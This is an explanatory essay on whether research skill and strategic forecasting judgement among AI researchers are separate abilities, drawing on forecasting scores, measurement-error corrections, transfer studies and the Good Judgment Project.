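# Whether technical research and strategic forecasting are different skills: the evidence

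## What the two skills are and how they can be measured

Technical research skill is the ability to choose workable problems, design and run experiments, and draw correct conclusions from them. Strategic judgement is the ability to reason well about long-run consequences, what institutions and people will do, and how likely events are. People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) systems often need both, because journalists, officials and conference audiences ask them about the future. No study appears to have measured both skills well in the same people, so the evidence on whether people who have one skill tend to have the other is indirect. It comes from sources as varied as forecasting tournaments and tests of AI systems.

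Neel Nanda researches mechanistic interpretability (working out from a neural network's internals how it produces its answers). In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Nanda describes how audiences at research talks ask whether the research will really help to make AI safe, or whether any of it matters if some companies ignore the problem. Nanda thinks they give the answers too much weight.

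Somebody who works with AI systems every day knows things that most commentators do not. But the answer to a question about governments depends on legislatures, budgets and rivalries between states, and an experiment on a neural network involves none of these.

### What each skill consists of

A research project starts with choosing a problem that is worth solving and can be solved with the time and computing power available. The team then designs an experiment. For example, a good test of whether a model works out sums or merely recalls answers from its training data uses sums that the data cannot have contained. In AI, carrying out the experiment mostly means writing and debugging code. Finally, the team interprets the result, deciding whether the effect is real, what else could have produced it, and how widely it applies.

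The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a slightly different list in *Practicing AI research*: choosing ideas, designing and executing experiments, writing the paper, and maximising its impact afterwards through talks, social media and released code. Wei thinks the last of these skills is the most underrated and the easiest to improve. Publicity affects who becomes famous, and so whom audiences ask about governments, but it has no bearing on whether a result is correct. Fame is therefore a poor measure of research skill, let alone of skill at strategic forecasting.

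The parts of research also take very unequal amounts of time. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight researchers described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Six stressed planning and forming hypotheses, but by their accounts this went quickly. Coding and debugging took up most of the time, even after people had become senior. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks done inside a leading AI company, in six categories, including maintaining large computing clusters. A researcher can therefore build a strong record largely on execution. The rest is research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and interpreting results. If any part of research carries over to strategy, it is probably this one.

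Strategic judgement also has several parts. One is tracing long-run consequences, such as whether publishing a safety technique would also help companies build more powerful systems sooner, and whether that would still matter in ten years. Another is knowing how institutions and the people in them behave, such as what a ministry can do without new legislation, or how a company reacts when a rival releases a product early. A third is calibrated prediction, which means giving probabilities that match how often the predicted events happen.

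Nanda's list of what an AI strategist needs to know draws on all of these. It includes whether a state will launch a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, how much extra cost companies will bear for safety, which companies will reach the most powerful systems first, and whether the worst dangers lie in accidents, misuse or people losing control of the systems. Most researchers reached their positions without being selected for such knowledge, and Nanda reports being one of them.

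The two skills overlap mainly in choosing what to research. Wei describes two ways of picking a topic, which are to take one that is already popular and do it better than everyone else, or to take one that may become popular next. The second requires a forecast about a scientific community, and a wrong forecast can waste a year or two of a researcher's work. Safety researchers must also forecast whether a method will work on future systems and whether companies will then adopt it, since it is worth developing only if both happen. Repeatedly getting such forecasts right is some evidence of strategic judgement, but solving problems that a supervisor chose is not, however hard the problems are.

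### Four things that "different" can mean

People who call research and strategy different skills may be making any of four claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The first is that the skills correlate weakly across people, so knowing how good someone is at research does little to predict how good they are at strategy. The second is that the skills require different knowledge, of statistics and training methods for research and of treaties and budgets for strategy. The third is that the conditions for learning differ, because an experimenter often finds out within days that a guess was wrong, while a strategist may wait a decade or never find out. The fourth is that getting better at experiments does not make anyone better at strategy.

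Marks in two subjects can correlate even when the subjects require separate knowledge and practice in one does little for the other. For example, pupils who do well in physics tend to do well in history, though the two subjects share almost no facts and solving physics problems doesn't teach history.

Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A journalist deciding whom to quote needs to know about the correlation, and can ignore where the skill came from. A young researcher deciding whether to spend a year on economic history needs to know about knowledge and transfer. The claims also need different evidence. Establishing a correlation requires testing the same people on both skills, while establishing transfer requires training people in one skill and then testing them on the other. An argument about how quickly strategists learn of their mistakes may be a good reason to expect a weak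 correlation, but it can't replace testing people.

### Scoring a forecaster

Prediction is the part of strategic judgement that psychologists and statisticians know best how to measure. They usually use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and only the first happens. The differences are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and their squares, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, average 0.137. Most of that score comes from the forecast of 0.6, because squaring gives large misses far more weight than small ones. Somebody who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25 whatever happened.

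Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probabilities they believe. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that honesty stops being the best strategy when only the winner gets a prize, because people in second or third place then have reason to exaggerate in the hope of winning. Pundits may have a similar incentive, since one bold call can make them famous.

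Some studies use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. It adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question it counts each miss twice, and always saying 0.5 scores 0.5. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), on a US forecasting competition, uses this scale, while MacKay uses the 0-to-1 scale with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. A score of 0.25 can mean guessing on the 0-to-1 scale but respectable work on the 0-to-2 scale. Scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster with no skill will score 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale by saying 10% every morning.

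A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. For example, suppose it rains in a town on three days in ten. Ada forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Her calibration is perfect, but she has no discrimination because she gives wet and dry days the same probability. Ben forecasts 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. His discrimination is perfect, but his calibration is poor because it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%.

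Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, review a standard way of splitting the score into these qualities:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster gets by always stating the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened. In the town it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Ada's score is also 0.21 (0.21 + 0 − 0), while Ben's is 0.16 (0.21 + 0.16 − 0.21), so he beats her despite his poor calibration. His neighbours could do even better if they learned to treat his 60% as a certainty. Technical knowledge of a subject would probably help mostly with discrimination, and a habit of checking one's past forecasts mostly with calibration. If so, a researcher's ranking of what is likely could deserve more trust than the percentages attached to it.

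Forecasts can be scored only on resolved questions, those whose answers are now known, and this limits what a score can cover. The tournament that Merkle and Hartman analyse ran for four years and included hundreds of questions on subjects such as elections, the eurozone crisis and the spread of disease. Some questions opened and closed within a week, and others stayed open for several months. Scores on such questions provide a good deal of evidence about calibrated prediction over short periods, some about the understanding of institutions, and very little about reasoning over decades.

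Luck is the other difficulty. MacKay imagines two forecasters answering questions whose true odds are even. One knows the true odds, and the other's probabilities are always ten percentage points off. The error worsens the second forecaster's score by an average of 0.01 a question, while chance moves the score on any one question by about 0.1. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400. MacKay won a mathematics department's tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, but thinks this was probably luck, since a convincing win would have needed a margin of about 0.02. Probably few AI researchers have published even 100 scorable forecasts about politics or society.

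### Why a real link can look weak

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose research skill and strategic judgement correlate at 0.6. People who are better at research than 84% of the population will then, on average, be better at strategy than about 73%. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure drops to about 62%, not much above the middle. Research skill is therefore a useful guide to whose strategic judgement to believe if the correlation is 0.6, but a weak one if it is 0.3, and poor measurement alone can make a true correlation of 0.6 appear as 0.3.

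The reliability of a measure is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them, the rest being noise. Noise in either measure shrinks a correlation by a known formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.3 (0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5)). In *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, Schmidt and Hunter (1999) describe two imaginary studies of the same pair of mental abilities, each with 3,000 people. The true correlation is 0.50 in both, but the studies seem to contradict each other because their tests differ in reliability. One uses tests with a reliability of 0.9 and reports a correlation of 0.45, while the other uses shorter tests with a reliability of 0.6 and reports 0.30.

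Skill at short-range forecasting seems easier to measure well than research taste. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that accounts for 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. For research taste, Chris Olah notes in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing an idea properly often takes several months, and recommends a mentor's rating from 1 to 10 as a quicker substitute. Such ratings depend heavily on the mentor. To build a test of research taste for AI models, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers at first agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements made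 with strong confidence. It reached 77% for pairs of proposals whose scores also differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading a proposal. A study that relied on one colleague's opinion of a researcher's ideas would be using a very noisy measure.

Anyone who knows the reliabilities of two measures can correct for measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Schmidt and Hunter think researchers should do this routinely, though they concede that in small samples the corrected figure can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. Nobody knows the reliabilities here, which is a larger problem because the correction depends on them. An observed correlation of 0.3 implies a true correlation of 0.33 if both measures have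 a reliability of 0.9, and 0.6 if both have a reliability of 0.5.

Even perfect measures would correlate less strongly in a sample selected for high scores on one of them, an effect called range restriction. McManus, Dewberry and colleagues (2013) give an extreme example in *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*. If a medical school admits only applicants with top grades in every subject, grades cannot correlate with anything among its students, but that doesn't mean applicants with bare passes would have done equally well. Across six groups of British medical students, they found an average correlation of 0.171 between selection measures and later performance. After correcting for selection, noise and the ceiling on top grades, they estimated a correlation of 0.450 for all applicants. In *Selection and academic success of medical students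 in Hamburg, Germany*, correcting for selection alone raised a correlation from 0.130 to 0.313.

AI researchers differ from medical students, but the same mechanism applies. Universities and employers have already selected professional researchers for research skill several times over, so comparing the better ones with the merely good ones will tend to understate any link between research skill and strategic judgement. Which correlation to use depends on the decision. Someone choosing between a leading researcher and a random member of the public as a guide to AI policy needs the correlation across the full range of research skill, while someone choosing between two leading researchers needs the smaller correlation found within that selected group.

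Selecting people on several qualities at once can erase a correlation or create a false negative one, not just shrink it. Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, found no significant correlation between height and success among 540 players in the American professional basketball league, even though heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3. Height clearly helps in basketball, but a short player reaches the league only by being exceptional in other ways, while a very tall one may get in mainly on height. Among those who get in, the shorter players' other strengths offset the taller players' height advantage. Huber and colleagues treat this as separate from range restriction because it occurs even when the sample covers nearly the full range of heights or test scores. In their simulations, rejecting as few as 5% of applicants could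 make a worthless test look negatively related to success.

Advisory boards and conference panels on AI may well recruit this way, choosing some members for their research and others for their grasp of policy. The two skills could then look unrelated, or even opposed, among the members, regardless of how they are related in the wider field. Huber and colleagues know of no technique that corrects for this selection effect.

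## The theoretical case for and against a difference

The main argument that research and strategy are different skills is about how people learn them. Neel Nanda made it in March 2025 in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*.

Nanda argues that strategy provides little feedback. Somebody reasoning about the next twenty years of AI has to extend past trends and draw analogies with things they understand better, and can seldom check the result by experiment. Nanda also claims that some researchers do well when they can correct their mistakes through experiments, but much worse when they can't. They form bad opinions about strategy and keep them because they never see evidence strong enough to change their minds.

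Research also gives limited practice in the thinking that strategy needs. Nanda thinks empirical work only somewhat exercises the ability to think clearly about confusing conceptual questions, and compares many of their own projects to picking low-hanging fruit. Strategy also needs political and economic knowledge, which employers don't select researchers for. The technical knowledge it requires is modest. Strategists need to know enough to notice when they are talking nonsense, or have experts at hand who will notice. They have very little need to write efficient code or know the latest papers, which matter a great deal in research.

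Nanda is less definite about how much a good research record should count, calling it "weak evidence" of good strategic judgement in the post's summary and "moderate evidence, but far from sufficient" later on. Ground-breaking work counts for more, such as Chris Olah's early research on circuits, the groups of connected neurons that carry out particular functions inside a network. Doing such work several times would count for more still, since a single success could be luck. But even this mainly shows that someone can achieve ambitious research goals, not necessarily that they can tell which goals will matter once AI matches human abilities.

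Nanda bases all this on experience and offers no measurements. Some researchers plausibly depend heavily on feedback, but nobody knows how many. The argument about selection also gives no reason to expect researchers to know unusually little about politics. If employers ignore political knowledge when they hire researchers, then researchers should know about as much about politics as other people of similar ability and education.

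### Replies to the argument

One reader who works in AI policy agreed with Nanda but thought the size of the gap depends on the field. The reader thought interpretability researchers find it harder to learn to think strategically because their field gives such good feedback. The reader expected research on AI's effects on society, where feedback is slower, to train strategic judgement better, and expected the same of much of social science. Nanda accepted that knowledge of society, politics and power is more relevant, but thought interpretability also trains some of the right qualities.

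Slow feedback forces people to practise reasoning under uncertainty, but it also lets them stay wrong for longer. A scholar can build a reputation on theories that persuade colleagues but are never tested against events. The same reader listed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama among the best strategic thinkers, and later called his prediction of an "end of history" infamous.

Readers also disagreed about how to recognise a good strategist. The policy specialist mostly looked for political influence, such as a senior government post or a role in shaping US export controls, arguing that people need strategic skill to change policy. Nanda replied that influence seems a very different skill, since many influential politicians have been incompetent at other things. The specialist also looked for people who had spotted an important idea years before it became relevant. Nanda regarded this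 as a special case of a good forecasting record.

When deciding whom to trust on strategy, Nanda prefers to look for a record of non-trivial predictions and a coherent picture of the world that seems to predict correctly. Nanda also gives credit to people who held views about interpretability that Nanda once thought ridiculous but later accepted. This last test measures foresight about a research field, so Nanda is assuming that at least this part of research skill carries over to strategy.

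Another reader thought the argument made little practical difference to outsiders. Even researchers may be unable to tell which of their colleagues are good strategists, so a member of the public who wants an opinion on AI's future may have no better authority than a researcher. A further comment argued that people who learn that every expert deserves less trust than they had thought should still listen to the same experts, but be less certain of the conclusions.

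### When experience produces expertise

Psychologists had worked out a general version of the feedback argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had spent his studying professionals with remarkably good intuitions. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they reported that they mostly agreed.

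They concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that indicate what is going on or what will happen next, which they call validity. People must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that the nurses were using real signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

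Machine-learning experiments meet the conditions fairly well, because a researcher can train hundreds of small models and the same mistakes tend to produce the same symptoms. Long-range political forecasting does not meet them well. Kahneman and Klein judged that long-term political forecasts, like predictions of individual share prices, have close to no validity. They relied mainly on Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, but they also offered a thought experiment in which the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were female. The twentieth century would then have been very different, but nobody can say how.

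This supports Nanda's distrust of researchers' opinions, but it also casts doubt on whether anyone else's are better. If the distant future is unpredictable, no strategist can become skilled at predicting it, and a diplomat's forecast for 2050 is no more reliable than a programmer's. Nanda holds that people vary a lot in strategic skill. For that to be true, the skill must be learnable, and poor feedback must stop most people from learning it. This is more plausible for questions about how ministries and companies will behave over a few years than for questions about what the world will be like in several decades. Kahneman and Klein class both warfare and poker as uncertain activities in which good moves still reliably improve the chances of success.

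The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" when feedback is clear and immediate, and "wicked" when it is delayed, ambiguous or distorted (Larrick and Feiler, 2015, *Expertise in Decision Making*). Weather forecasters work in a kind environment because they make a forecast every day and learn within 24 hours whether it was right. In one study, it rained on 90% of the occasions when they had said the chance was 90%. Managers who hire people work in a more wicked environment because they see how the successful candidates perform but never see how the rejected ones would have done.

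Wicked environments can be worse than having no feedback, because they can teach people to trust bad judgements. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, an AI strategist who predicts that two countries will race to build powerful AI may persuade one of them to start, and then take the race as proof of good judgement. A government that delays an AI system will also never see what would have happened without the delay.

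In the earlier paper *Competence in experts*, the psychologist James Shanteau (1992) noticed that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different ones. Those who thought poorly of experts had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had looked at people who work on stable subject matter, such as physicists. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, Shanteau found evidence of expertise among astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

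The division matches the one between research and strategy quite closely, with physicists on one side and intelligence analysts on the other. But it compares how well each profession does its own work. Nobody gave the physicists the intelligence analysts' questions, so the lists can't show whether physicists would have done better or worse. The lists suggest that strategy is hard for everyone, but researchers could still be better at it than other people.

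Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were expert at some parts of their jobs and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Other people find it hard to recognize, and often the experts themselves do too. A financial analyst who is good at judging a company's commercial prospects can easily believe, wrongly, that this skill extends to judging whether its shares are underpriced. An AI researcher who knows what the newest models can do could make the same mistake about predicting how soon businesses will rely on them.

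When they discussed confidence, Kahneman was thinking of people in finance, psychotherapy and intelligence, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones. Klein was thinking of engineers and weather forecasters, who usually refuse to answer questions outside their own area. Klein's experts have standard methods and clear feedback, and they suffer directly when they are wrong. AI researchers also have such methods and feedback in their research, but they face almost no consequences for a bad answer about geopolitics at the end of a talk.

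People who know more about a subject can still be overconfident about it. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which information technology professionals and students answered questions about technology by giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answers. The professionals' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower. Both groups' ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

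The first of two gaps in the feedback argument is that people can also learn from other people's mistakes. Larrick and Feiler point out that nobody needs to eat poisonous mushrooms to learn which ones to avoid, because earlier generations already found out. A strategist can likewise learn from the history of nuclear weapons or financial regulation, where the outcomes are known. This makes strategic judgement easier to acquire than Nanda's first step implies. But it also strengthens the point about knowledge, because a researcher benefits only by reading the history.

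The other gap is that Kahneman and Klein are writing about intuition, while a strategist can also calculate. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein think formulas have the advantage where cues are weak, because they can detect faint regularities and use them consistently. Someone who forecasts by counting past cases could therefore do better than someone with a lifetime of political experience, and researchers are used to working with numbers.

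However, they don't always use that training. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would want in various experiments. Many relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew the rules for choosing correctly. Researchers may well neglect their statistical training in the same way when they answer questions about China.

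### How far skills carry over

Practice at research might help researchers with strategy, even if they have had no practice at strategy itself. Teachers once had great faith in this kind of transfer. According to the US National Academies, the doctrine of "formal discipline", widespread around 1900, held that learning Latin and other difficult subjects developed general mental skills. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the idea in 1901.

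In Thorndike and Woodworth's best-known experiment, people estimated the areas of paper rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They became much better over a thousand or more trials. Thorndike and Woodworth then tested them on other shapes and sizes, and found that most of them improved less on different shapes than on similar ones. Skill could differ even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth checked six sets of results for such jumps and calculated that four had too many to be plausibly explained by chance. They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements.

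Later work on training has mostly supported their sweeping conclusion, although they tested only a few people, on tasks much simpler than research. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) combined the results of 14 earlier reviews of programmes that used chess, music, video games and memory exercises, with almost 22,000 participants. People got better at tasks close to those they had practised. On distant tasks, the average benefit was 0.12 standard deviations (a full standard deviation would move an average person ahead of about 84% of the population). This benefit fell to zero after correcting for journals' preference for positive results and counting only studies whose control groups also did some activity.

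These studies tested training programmes. A decade of designing experiments might have effects that a course of memory exercises can't, but no randomised trial has tested this.

Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) gives a reason not to dismiss transfer altogether. Psychologists had argued about transfer for a century without settling anything, and Barnett and Ceci think this was because they were comparing very different cases. The paper lists nine ways in which a new task can be near to or far from the original one. For example, the new task may involve another field of knowledge, come years later, or serve another purpose. What people carry over can also range from a fixed procedure to a general principle. The paper finds substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions and no evidence either way for many others. Work on treaties is far from work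 on neural networks in most of these respects, so a researcher who does carry something over will probably carry over a principle.

Statistical principles are the best candidates for skills that carry over from research to forecasting. Larrick and Feiler describe experiments where brief training on the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples are more reliable than small ones, improved people's reasoning about everyday problems. Training in weighing costs and benefits also improved decisions made a month later in a different setting. A researcher who has learned to distrust small samples, look for other explanations and seek out contrary evidence may do the same with a claim about arms control. But Larrick and Feiler suspect that such habits help mainly with setting out a problem and gathering information. Deciding how much weight to give each piece of information still takes knowledge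 of the subject.

### General mental ability

Even so, good researchers may also be good strategists. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) observes that chess masters are more intelligent than average, although teaching children chess does little or nothing for their intelligence. The difference arises because clever people are more likely to become chess masters. Research could select for ability in the same way, in which case the best researchers would tend to be good at strategy even if their research had taught them nothing about it.

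The evidence for a shared ability is strong. Around 1900 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who got good marks in one school subject tended to get good marks in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in mental tests of almost every kind, even ones that seem unrelated, such as vocabulary and mentally rotating shapes. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks it among the best-established findings in psychology. However, *g versus c* notes that some items within intelligence tests show low, zero or even negative correlations with the rest. Still, it would be surprising if the people who did well at one demanding mental task did badly at another.

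Psychologists summarise the pattern with a single number for each person, called general mental ability or *g*. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people's scores on intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, and it also predicts job performance and income. A widely used definition of intelligence, quoted in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly, all of which are useful to a strategist. Learning quickly also bears on Nanda's point about knowledge, because a very able researcher who studied politics could perhaps catch up with the specialists faster than most people.

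Thorndike and Woodworth believed in 1901 that the correlations were mostly absent, citing a study of Columbia University students that had found hardly any relation between different tests. But universities select their students, which narrows the range of ability, and this range restriction may have hidden much of the link.

The cause of the correlations is less clear. Spearman thought that one underlying ability contributes to every task. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* traces a rival account to Godfrey Thomson and to Thorndike himself. In this account, the mind uses many small processes, and any two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones. Both accounts predict a positive correlation between research and strategy, but in the second its size depends on how many processes the two share. Research and strategy both involve following a long argument,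 while debugging code and guessing what a minister will do probably have less in common.

Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how large the correlation might be. Suppose that general ability is the only thing linking two skills. Their correlation is then

r = √(share of differences in one skill due to general ability × share in the other)

If general ability accounts for 60% of the differences between people in each skill, the correlation between the two skills is 0.6, and if it accounts for 30%, the correlation is 0.3. Nobody has measured these shares for research or strategy. They are probably lower than for intelligence tests, because success in either skill also depends on motivation, experience and specific knowledge. But other shared traits, such as a willingness to admit mistakes, would raise the correlation. So 0.3 and 0.6 seem reasonable as low and high guesses.

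### What a modest correlation implies

Kahneman and Klein describe a question that shows how people misuse a correlation. People are told that Julie, who is about to graduate from university, could read fluently at the age of four, and are asked to guess her average marks. Most immediately think of marks about as impressive as her early reading, because they answer an easier question about how remarkable she was as a child. But reading early is only loosely related to doing well at university, so the best guess is much closer to the average. Someone who hears a brilliant research talk and expects equally brilliant answers about the future of governments makes the same mistake.

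If both skills follow bell curves, a researcher who is better at research than 99% of the population is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.3 between the skills, the best guess is that this researcher is 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.70 standard deviations above the average in strategy, which is about the 76th percentile.

Researchers will vary widely around that figure. Among people who are equally good at research, the standard deviation of strategic skill is √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.95, almost as large as in the whole population. People at the 99th percentile in research would have to be 1.63 above their expected level to be in the top 1% for strategy, and only about 4% of them are. The table gives the results for this group.

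| Correlation between the skills | Expected percentile in strategy | Chance of being above average in strategy | Chance of being in the top 1% in strategy | Chance of being a better strategist than a researcher at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 76th | 77% | 4% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 92nd | 96% | 12% | 71% |

Both sides are partly right. Even at a correlation of 0.3, a top researcher is probably above average at strategy and is four times as likely as a random person to be among the very best strategists. But even at 0.6, 88% of top researchers are not in that group. In a city of 100,000 adults, 1,000 people would be in the top 1% for research and 1,000 in the top 1% for strategy. About 56 people would be in both groups at a correlation of 0.3 and about 190 at 0.6, so in either case most of the best strategists would not be among the best researchers.

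The last column matters to a conference organiser choosing between two researchers. With a correlation of 0.3, choosing the more distinguished one for guidance on strategy is only a little better than tossing a coin. Nanda's terms "weak" and "moderate" fit the two correlations reasonably well, and the difference between the correlations matters more for this choice than for deciding whether to listen to researchers at all.

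The same arithmetic partly answers the objection that outsiders have nobody better to ask, because a fairly good score on a more relevant measure can indicate better strategic judgement than an outstanding score on a less relevant one. Suppose that some other sign of strategic judgement, such as a record of accurate forecasts, correlates with it at 0.6. A person at the 90th percentile on that sign would have an expected position at the 78th percentile in strategy, slightly above the 76th for a researcher at the 99th percentile when research skill correlates with strategic judgement at 0.3.

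Where no such record exists, an outsider can still ask several people. Nanda recommends learning many people's views well enough to argue for them, then forming an overall view. Larrick and Feiler describe a more mechanical method, in which the outsider chooses about five judges using whatever weak signs of expertise are available and averages their answers. This worked well in tests across a wide range of conditions because the judges' errors partly cancelled out. It works best when the judges make different mistakes, but AI researchers may make similar ones. Nanda warns that people's opinions often reflect those of whoever they talk to most, so asking five colleagues from one company may be little better than asking one.

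## What distinguishes accurate forecasters from other people

Psychologists have given well over a thousand people tests of reasoning and knowledge, and then scored their forecasts of world events. Most of the forecasts were about events only a few weeks or months away. None of these studies measured skill at research, but they can show which traits accurate forecasters tend to have, and so whether a research career is likely to select people with those traits.

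### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, beat the other four in each of the first two years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the project's volunteers who had taken part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts.

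The volunteers first took about two hours of tests. Over the two years they received 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date, or whether a credit rating agency would downgrade Greece's debt. Questions stayed open for an average of 109 days. Volunteers chose which ones to answer and could change their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed. They earned a few hundred dollars for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

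The average volunteer scored 0.30 on the 0-to-2 version of the Brier scale, better than the 0.53 they would have scored by giving every possible answer the same probability. Some people were consistently better than others. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, and the best group stayed ahead by about half a standard deviation for the rest of the tournament. People who did well on questions about one part of the world tended to do well on other parts, and people who did well on short questions tended to do well on longer ones. This suggests that short-range political forecasting is a real and fairly general skill.

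Mellers and colleagues think people could learn to forecast well in the tournament because it met Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise. The average volunteer answered 121 questions and saw updated scores whenever a question closed. A researcher who answers a question about governments after a talk hasn't had that kind of practice.

The table shows how strongly each trait the project measured correlated with accuracy. A positive number means that people with more of the trait tended to forecast more accurately.

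| What the project measured | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Finding patterns in abstract shapes | 0.23 |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers to short puzzles | 0.15 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Knowledge of current affairs (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Open-minded thinking, as people described themselves | 0.10 |
| Having taken a short course in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
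| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts made on each question | 0.49 |

Combined scores on the reasoning tests correlated with accuracy at 0.22, and so accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. The figure would probably be higher in the general population, because the volunteers were highly selected. The project accepted only people with a degree, and 64% of the volunteers had some postgraduate training. They averaged 8.6 out of 12 on the shape puzzles, compared with 7.1 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, and did about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the short puzzles. But AI researchers are also highly selected, so 0.22 may be close to the right figure for choosing between two of them.

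The correlation for numeracy is probably low because the test was bad. It had three questions, which 93%, 92% and 86% of the volunteers answered correctly, and its reliability was only 0.11. Correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation from 0.09 to about 0.29, the same as the corrected figure for the shape puzzles, but a correction that large is little better than a guess.

Knowledge of current affairs predicted accuracy about as well as reasoning did. Volunteers answered true-or-false questions, such as whether Armenia and Azerbaijan had formally settled their border dispute, and their combined score on the two knowledge tests also correlated with accuracy at 0.22. Strong reasoners knew hardly more about politics than weaker ones. Correlations between the reasoning and knowledge tests ranged from 0.01 to 0.12, and all would stay below 0.2 after correction for measurement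 error. This supports Nanda's point, at least among well-educated people, that strategy requires knowledge that technical ability does not provide.

Reasoning ability also seemed to matter less as people gained practice. Scores on the shape puzzles correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. If practice caused the drop, an excellent researcher has a smaller advantage over experienced forecasters than over other beginners.

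The largest correlation in the table, between accuracy and making more forecasts on each question, partly reflects timing. Someone who revises a forecast the week before an election knows more than someone who last looked three months earlier. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared, while the other links with accuracy remained strong. Following the news closely therefore helps people who keep revising an answer, but the habit of revising doesn't help someone who answers a question only once.

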